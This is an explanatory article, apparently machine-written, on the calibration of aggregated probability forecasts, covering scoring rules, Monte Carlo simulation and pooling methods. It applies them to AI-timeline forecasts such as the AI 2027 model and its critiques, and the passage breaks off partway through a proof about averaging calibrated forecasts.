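# Calibration of aggregated forecasts for AI milestones

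## Probability forecasts and what calibration means

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to something that may or may not happen. Suppose one forecast gives a 70% chance that a basketball team will win tonight, and another gives a 70% chance that some AI system will reach a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) before the end of next year. The two numbers mean the same thing, but only the basketball forecast is easy to check. Leagues play hundreds or thousands of games a year, so anyone who forecasts them soon has many 70% forecasts to compare with the results. An AI milestone (a defined event or level in what AI systems can do, or in how widely people use them) happens once, and few others resemble it closely.

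Governments and investors plan around forecasts of AI milestones. Many of the forecasts they see are aggregates, single figures that somebody has computed from many people's estimates or from many runs of a model. How far to trust such a figure depends largely on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p$$

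for every value of $p$ that the forecaster uses. Of all the events given 70%, about 70% happen, and of all the events given 10%, about 10% do.

### Why one outcome cannot show calibration

Calibration describes a group of forecasts, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. FlowingData's *calculating win probabilities* (2022) explains this with sports. If a model gives a team a 90% chance of winning and the team loses, the model may still be well calibrated. It is miscalibrated if the teams it gives a 90% chance win far fewer than 90 of every 100 games.

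A single result can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, but it still carries some information about other forecasts. If one forecaster gave the losing favorite a 90% chance of winning and another gave it 50%, the loss was five times as likely under the second forecast, so a reader should trust the second forecaster somewhat more. This comparison covers only one game, so it can't show whether events that either forecaster gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

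Calibration also depends on which forecasts go into the group. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes on 210,608 Kalshi contracts. Sports prices in the last two days before a market closes match the outcomes fairly well, but a politics contract at 70 cents a week before closing corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Even sports prices are unreliable at the very end. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that hockey contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never paid out. A claim that a market is calibrated therefore needs to specify the type of event and how long before the outcome the prices were taken.

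### Reliability diagrams

The usual way to assess calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots how often the events in each bin happened against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If events forecast at 80% happen 90% of the time and events forecast at 20% happen 10% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

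The shape of a reliability diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew diagrams for 86 days of rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, going from 9 bins to 10 or 11 changed the curve drastically. They propose using isotonic regression to determine the bins from the data. This method assumes only that events do not become rarer as the forecast probability rises. Wherever the observed frequencies violate that assumption, it merges neighboring forecasts into one bin.

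One of the methods at Niamey was the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which consists of 52 runs of a weather model. The forecast probability of rain is the share of runs with rain. On days when 21 to 42 runs had rain (40% to 81%), it rained 48% of the time. On days when 9 to 20 runs had rain (17% to 38%), it rained 12.5% of the time, which is lower than any forecast in that range. Although this was one of the world's leading weather models, its share of runs with rain needed correction before anyone could use it as a frequency.

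Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal, showing how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from it by chance. The band depends on the cases being independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful for successive days of weather and even more doubtful for AI milestones, where one surprise tends to bring others.

### The Brier score and its parts

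A diagram does not rank forecasters. For that, people use a scoring rule, and the most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. According to Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, perfect foresight scores 0, stating 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

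Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25. In general, a person who believes $p$ and states $x$ expects $p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$, which is lowest at $x = p$. Statisticians call such a rule proper.

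Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on events forecast at 70% and 0.25 on events forecast at 50%. A mediocre overall score can therefore result from poor forecasting or hard questions, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

Splitting the score helps. Statisticians write the mean score as

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

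Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if each forecast were replaced with the observed frequency for forecasts like it. Discrimination is how much better those corrected forecasts score than a forecast that always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Uncertainty is the score of that base-rate forecast. It depends on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. The three components at Niamey were as follows:

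| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | .266 | .066 | .044 | .244 |
| Climatology (rain frequencies in past years) | .234 | .022 | .032 | .244 |
| European ensemble after statistical correction | .232 | .018 | .030 | .244 |
| Statistical model built on past data | .206 | .017 | .056 | .244 |

The European ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of that season's base rate would have (.266 against .244), although nobody could have known that base rate in advance. The ensemble discriminated between wet and dry days better than climatology did, but its miscalibration outweighed this advantage. Statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination.

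### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster can also be well calibrated but fail to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that a model that gives every case the base rate is well calibrated and has zero discrimination. Of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data with a definite outcome, 38.1% came out "yes". Someone who had put 38% on each of them would have been calibrated over the whole exchange, but the forecasts would have been useless for deciding about a particular contract. They would also have been miscalibrated for weather contracts, only 24% of which came out "yes".

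That person's forecasts lack sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100% or, for quantities, how narrow their ranges are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcome is known. Statisticians commonly seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, is consistent with this goal, since a calibrated forecaster's expected score on an event with forecast probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at 70% but only 0.09 at 90%. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) derives the more general result that, among calibrated forecasts, the sharpest have the lowest expected loss. This relation doesn't hold without calibration, because a very sharp forecast may just be overconfident.

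### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not.

The two rules differ most when an event happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. A forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast later. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) scored four organizations' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against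 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score.

The right scoring rule depends on what the forecasts are for. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable for one wrong 0% forecast to outweigh all of a forecaster's other predictions. But for a reader who cares about a small chance of a very early or very disruptive AI milestone, the difference between 1% and 0.1% may matter most, and it barely affects the Brier score.

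### Forecasts of dates and quantities

Many AI forecasts concern a date or a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, so forecasters state several percentiles. For example, in spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, asked when most of its own panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

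The years from 2039 to 2065 form a 50% interval. Like the forecast for the single basketball game, this interval can't be checked on its own. But over many questions, about half of the outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 50% intervals and about 90% inside the 90% intervals. Statisticians call the observed share coverage. If only a third of outcomes fall inside the 50% intervals, the forecaster's ranges are probably too narrow. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses this check for economic forecasts.

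A finer check records the percentile at which each outcome fell. If the panel's condition had come true in 2039, that outcome would be at the 25th percentile of the experts' forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, as *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) explains for weather. Clusters at both ends mean the ranges were too narrow, and a cluster in the middle means they were too wide. When the forecasts are of dates, a cluster at the low percentiles means events are happening earlier than the forecaster expected. Coverage alone would not reveal this bias because it counts early and late misses alike.

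Metaculus scores date forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. A date forecast implies a probability that the event happens by 2030, another that it happens by 2031, and so on for every cutoff. The score is in effect the average of the Brier scores of these yes-or-no forecasts, so it reflects both calibration and sharpness.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will not see exactly 70% of 70% events happen. If the events are independent, the observed share has a standard error of

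$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of a win in each of 1,000 independent games, the standard error of the observed share of wins is about 1.4 percentage points, so that share will nearly always lie between 67% and 73%. With 20 independent AI questions at the same probability, the standard error is about 10 points, and anything from 10 to 18 events is compatible with good calibration.

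The range of 10 to 18 is wide enough that bad forecasters often fall within it. Suppose an overconfident forecaster gives a 70% chance to events that happen 55% of the time. On 20 such questions, the number of events that happen will still be between 10 and 18 about three times in four. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes 84 questions, all forecast at about 70%.

Real sets of AI questions are fairly small. Metaculus reviewed its record on 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had been resolved, meaning their outcomes had been officially decided. If the forecasts had been spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would have held six or seven questions, and the standard error of the observed frequency in the 70% bin would have been about 18 percentage points. The staff concluded that they could neither claim good calibration nor rule it out. They also simulated the outcomes many times,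 treating the platform's average forecast on each question as the true probability. Nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a worse Brier score than the real one. The real score was therefore consistent with good calibration, but also with moderate overconfidence. The simulation also drew each question's outcome independently, which makes the test look stronger than it was.

A large dataset can contain few independent outcomes. Moshrefi had 13 million trades on professional basketball, but they covered only eleven weeks of games, and every trade on a game shares its result. The $n$ in the formula is therefore closer to the number of games than to the number of trades.

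American presidential elections also provide few outcomes for checking calibration. They come every four years, so 20 of them take about 80 years. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that when calibration is so hard to evaluate, incentives can affect how much uncertainty forecasters choose to state. The same could easily happen with AI forecasts.

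### Who makes aggregate AI forecasts

Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities and usually report the median. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known series of these surveys. Language models largely drafted the report, and Sarma and colleagues checked it. In the series' 2023 round, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the round a year before. When asked about the full automation of labor, respondents gave a median of 2116, although most people would expect the two answers to be close.

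Other panels include superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. On the AGI question above, the superforecasters' middle date was 2047, close to the experts' 2050.

Metaculus, which anyone can join, combines its users' forecasts into a running median and also computes a version that gives more weight to people with better records. In early 2026 its community predicted AGI in about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the platform's criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, the aggregate forecast is a price, and traders can lose money if they are wrong. This incentive to be accurate is weaker for distant milestones, because a bet ties up the trader's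 money until the question resolves.

A simulation model can produce a forecast without a crowd of forecasters. A researcher writes down how computing power, spending and research effort might drive AI progress, sets a range for each uncertain quantity, and has a computer run the model thousands of times. The forecast is the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by a given date, just as the forecast of rain at Niamey is the share of runs in which it rains there.

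## How Monte Carlo simulation turns assumptions into probabilities

Forecasts that count the share of runs in which something happens come from Monte Carlo simulation. The procedure is the same for rain, basketball and AI:

1. Write a model, a set of formulas that turn inputs (team strengths, say) into an outcome (a winner).
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and decide which inputs tend to be high or low together.
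3. Have a computer draw one value for each input at random.
4. Run the model on those values and record the outcome.
5. Repeat the draw and the run thousands of times. The share of runs in which the event happens is the estimate of its probability.

All of the forecaster's knowledge goes in at the first two steps. After that the computer only does arithmetic, so the resulting probability can't be better than the model and the distributions.

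### A playoff series

Many sports forecasters use Elo ratings, a measure of strength that began in chess. If one team's rating is $d$ points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning a game is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point Elo lead gives the favorite a 64% chance of winning each game. To simulate a best-of-seven series, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each game, awards the game to the favorite if the number is below 0.64, and stops when one team has four wins. Over many runs, the favorite wins about 78% of the series, and the underdog wins in four straight games about 1.7% of the time.

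This case is simple enough to check by hand. If the favorite wins each game with probability $p$ and loses with probability $q = 1 - p$, its chance of winning the series is $p^4(1 + 4q + 10q^2 + 20q^3)$. The coefficients 1, 4, 10 and 20 are the numbers of orders in which it can lose zero, one, two or three games before its fourth win. The underdog's chance of a sweep is $q^4$.

So far the simulation has fixed the lead at 100 points, but ratings are estimates. Suppose the true lead is equally likely to be 0 or 200, which still averages 100. The computer now draws the lead at the start of each run and uses it for the whole series. The last column below shows the results when it draws a new lead before every game instead.

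| | Lead always 100 | Lead 0 or 200, one draw per series | Lead 0 or 200, new draw each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite wins a given game | 64% | 63% | 63% |
| Favorite wins the series | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| Favorite sweeps | 17% | 20% | 16% |
| Underdog sweeps | 1.7% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

The chance of an underdog sweep nearly doubles because all the games share the same error, although the forecast for a single game hardly changes. If the teams are really equal, they are equal in every game, so four straight upsets are less surprising. When the simulation draws a new error for each game, the errors mostly cancel out and the sweep stays rare.

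Uncertainty shared by all the games therefore makes extreme outcomes more likely. A modeler who leaves it out can get single games about right and still be badly wrong about the chance of those outcomes. Election forecasters face the same problem with polling errors, which often favor the same party in many states at once.

### Sampling error and model error

A simulation with a finite number of runs gives a slightly different answer each time. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the event's probability under the model and $N$ is the number of independent runs. With 10,000 runs, a 1% result has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A hundred times as many runs would make this sampling error ten times smaller.

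Model error is the difference between the model's probability and the correct one. A million runs with the lead fixed at 100 points would put the underdog's chance of a sweep at 1.7%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. If the lead is actually equally likely to be 0 or 200 points, the correct probability is 3.3%. More runs would reduce the standard error but not the model error.

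The size of the model error can be measured only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. For single games, the evidence is fairly good. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with a statistical model that used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The market's root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier score) was only 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference of at most about 0.004 in the Brier score. Unless the simple model was better than the market at telling winners from losers, its miscalibration can't have exceeded the market's by more than that. By comparison, the European rain ensemble at Niamey had a miscalibration of 0.066.

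Such models may look better calibrated on sports than they would on other questions, though. As Astral Codex Ten points out, leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games hard to predict, so a sensible model rarely gives probabilities far from 50% and has little room to be overconfident.

A season simulation uses these single-game probabilities as inputs, but its main results are much harder to check because a league has only one champion a year. The playoff example shows that good probabilities for games do not guarantee good ones for titles. Presidential elections are even less frequent than championships, and the fifty state results on one night are far from fifty independent tests if they share a polling error.

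### An AI milestone four doublings away

Several AI forecasts start from a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the best system has a time horizon of one hour and the milestone is 16 hours, which is four doublings away. The forecaster represents the uncertain doubling time with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 5 months and an 80% range of 3 to 8.3 months. Lognormal means that the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, so the doubling time can't be negative and its distribution stretches further toward long times than short ones.

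Each run draws one doubling time and multiplies it by four. The median wait is 20 months, the 80% range is about 12 to 33 months, and the chance that the milestone arrives within 12 months is 10%. Each run uses a single doubling time for the same reason that each series used a single rating lead. If the computer drew a new doubling time for each of the four doublings, fast and slow ones would offset each other and the chance within 12 months would fall below 1%. Separate draws would be appropriate if the pace varied from one doubling to the next, but not if the forecaster is just unsure of the long-run pace.

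The forecaster may also be unsure what the milestone requires. Suppose half the runs require eight doublings (256 hours) instead of four. Eight doublings in a year would require a doubling time of 1.5 months, which almost never occurs in the runs, so the chance of reaching the milestone within 12 months drops from 10% to 5%. The median wait rises to 28 months, and the 90th percentile rises from 33 to 56 months.

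The early tail probability halved between the two versions because the forecaster became less certain about a definition, not because anything about AI changed. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on either figure would be 0.3 percentage points or less.

### The model behind AI 2027

The best-known simulation of this kind accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI takes over its own development, with a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains how the group estimated that date. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5%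 of its computing power.

They used two methods. The time-horizon method is similar to the illustrative case above but has more inputs. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9). Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks, with a range of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate for this requirement was six weeks.

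Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is six years. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, which in this model means that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

and 16 doublings take only about three years. The simulation then adds time for making the system fast and cheap, subtracts a little because companies have better models than the public does, and speeds up the whole process as AI begins to help with AI research.

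The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. Lifland's central estimates for individual gaps ranged from 1.4 to 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation draws the times for the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably will be too. This correlation widens the range of totals, as it did in the playoff series.

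FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own inputs. The table gives each median date, with the 80% range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
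| Time-horizon method, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – | – |

Different people's inputs to the same benchmarks-and-gaps method move the median by five years. All three forecasts in the "overall judgment" row are later than the simulations above them. One reason, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, is that it is hard to consider every factor while working inside a model. FutureSearch and the AI Futures Project both think there is a significant probability that something outside the model will greatly delay superhuman coders.

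The May 2025 revision lets readers compare sampling error with model error. Lifland changed how the simulation handled diminishing returns to research, among other things, and the medians moved by 18 and 15 months. He estimated the effect of each change from 5,000 runs, so the estimates were imprecise by only a month or two. In December 2025 the authors also disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which shifted the forecast by about nine months. In their worked example, the speedup at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06.

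The group's 2027 forecast was closer to the mode, the single most likely year, than to the median, though readers often took it for the median. When a distribution has a long late tail, the mode comes before the median. Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, for example, had a mode of 2027 and a median of December 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a newer median-based figure, which made the group's change of mind look larger than it was.

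The median of all the runs can differ from the result of one run with every input at its median. With median inputs, the time-horizon method gives January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential. The median of the full simulation was August 2027, between those two dates.

### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was the superexponential curve. As $n$ grows in the formula above, $0.9^n$ shrinks toward zero and the total time approaches $T_0/0.1$. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon reaches infinity on a fixed date, regardless of where it starts or how high the bar for a superhuman coder is. When one Reddit user changed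 the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

As titotal conceded, that property alone doesn't make the curve wrong, since a formula can be a fair approximation for a few years and become inaccurate later. But the curve needs good evidence, and titotal found little. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued, for instance, that going from one-month to two-month tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They had also pointed to METR's faster trend since 2024, but many other curves would fit that trend equally well.

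Every superexponential run also used exactly 10%, although that figure was one of the most influential in the model, and every run started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars. This was like treating an estimated lead in the playoff series as a fact. Lifland's May revision, which he made public only in June, added uncertainty about the 10%.

To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one, a version of the group's own curve, reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to trust. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

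Lifland replied in a comment under the critique, also on behalf of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He accepted several errors, including that a graph the group had circulated did not represent the model's typical run, and the group paid titotal a $500 bounty. He also agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He did not concede the main point. He argued that nobody has data on every factor that matters, so a forecaster has to estimate some of them by judgment, and that leaving them out would be worse. He considered the model the least bad one available.

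Lifland's revised simulations gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In his reply, he wrote that the chance would be significantly lower without the built-in superexponential growth, but still above 10%. That supports his claim that an early date does not depend entirely on the disputed curve, but it also means that a large part of the published probability came from a choice that METR's data could neither confirm nor rule out. Readers could easily miss this dependence when they see a figure such as "30%" from thousands of runs.

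### The December 2025 replacement and the 2026 updates

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced both methods with a single simulation. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, which is a somewhat weaker condition than a superhuman coder. The model still relies on METR's time horizons, but it ties them to "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of to calendar time. Effective compute grows with hardware, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research. Ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, and experiments also need computing power, so faster coding helps less than it did in the old model.

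With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon method (the superexponential case) to December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues broke down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |
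| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this revision came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied. Nearly all the rest came from the authors changing their view of how AI research works. A revision this large within nine months is good evidence that the original model's error was large, though it doesn't prove that the new model is right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the new simulation's results. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the simulation's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions. These adjustments are sensible, but they are judgments about the model and could not have come from running it more times.

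The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR had revised its test and measured newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

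By August the group had become less comfortable relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, which was also titotal's complaint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods of estimating when the milestone will arrive. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Each author weighted the three methods, and the overall forecast is a mixture of the methods' distributions.

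The group also published a simplified version of the uplift method that needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. This calculation is almost the same as the one in the illustrative case above.

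All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods are not independent. The same people chose the inputs, and all three methods use the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift every date in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views. Brendan Halstead thought the simulation was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

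### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

The results varied widely by subject. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI's speedup of research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had come to think that they had overestimated the initial speedup.

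The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% as their working figure. Part of the increase may come from their dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years from publication to the start of 2027 would become 2.33 years, and the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's descriptive predictions for mid-2026 had also failed. For example, as far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, China had not merged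 its AI projects into a single national effort.

A pace of 65% or 75% helps show whether the scenario was roughly on track, but it does not test the simulation's calibration. The scenario is a single fast path with no probabilities attached, while the simulation produced thousands of paths, including slower ones. Falling behind the scenario is therefore compatible with a distribution that was well calibrated, too early, or even too late.

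The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving about two years after publication, while the overall median of Lifland, a co-author, was 2030, about five years after. On the graders' assumption of a constant pace, his median corresponded to about 40% of the scenario's speed. A pace of 65% or 75% therefore makes the scenario look too fast and Lifland's median look too slow, but neither comparison shows whether his 80% range was the right width.

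Testing the distribution would require recording the percentile at which each outcome fell among all the runs. The published grading comes closest to this for time horizons. After METR's revision of its test, the 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. But this compares reality only with the runs that match the scenario, so it gives no percentile among all runs. Even a full comparison would yield only one percentile per quantity per date, and these percentiles would not be independent, because time horizons, revenue and coding uplift tend to be high or low together.

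## Combining several forecasters' probabilities for one event

Surveys, forecasting platforms and teams of AI systems give many separate probabilities for the same event, whereas a simulation gives one distribution for each set of inputs. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the probabilities. The usual rules give similar answers when the forecasters roughly agree. They also share a bias, in that averaging forecasts generally gives a miscalibrated result even if every forecaster is calibrated.

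### Three averages of the same five forecasts

Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will reach some benchmark score by the end of next year. Their probabilities are 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 85%.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean,

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and sum to 1. With equal weights it is the ordinary mean, here 62%. The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, here 60%.

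The logarithmic pool works with odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It is the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, turned back into a probability:

$$\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

The five odds are 0.67, 1.22, 1.5, 2.33 and 5.67. Their geometric mean is 1.74, which corresponds to a probability of 64%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) gives the same result.

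For moderate probabilities like these, the choice of rule changes the aggregate by only four percentage points. The rules differ more in how they react to a single confident forecaster. If the highest forecast rises from 85% to 95%, the median stays at 60%, the mean rises to 64% and the logarithmic pool rises to 69%. The rules differ much more when probabilities are very small.

Each rule fits a different view of why forecasters disagree. The mean is right if one of the five forecasters has the correct model and nobody knows which one. The median protects against a few careless or dishonest forecasts, which is useful on a platform that anyone can join. The logarithmic pool works in log-odds, where each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount because it multiplies the odds by some factor.

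### Why the mean of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them get nonzero weight. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result from probabilities to forecasts of quantities. The proof takes only a few lines for the equal-weight mean of two forecasts.

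Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two forecasts, and let $E$ stand for the average over many questions. If both forecasters are calibrated, the average of $Y$ at each value of $p_1$ is $p_1$ itself, so

$$E[Yp_1] = E[p_1^2] \quad\text{and likewise}\quad E[Yp_2] = E[p_2^2]$$

Now take the mean, $m = (p_1+p_2)/2$. From the two equations above,

$$E[Ym] = \frac{E[p_1^2] + E[p_2^2]}{2}$$

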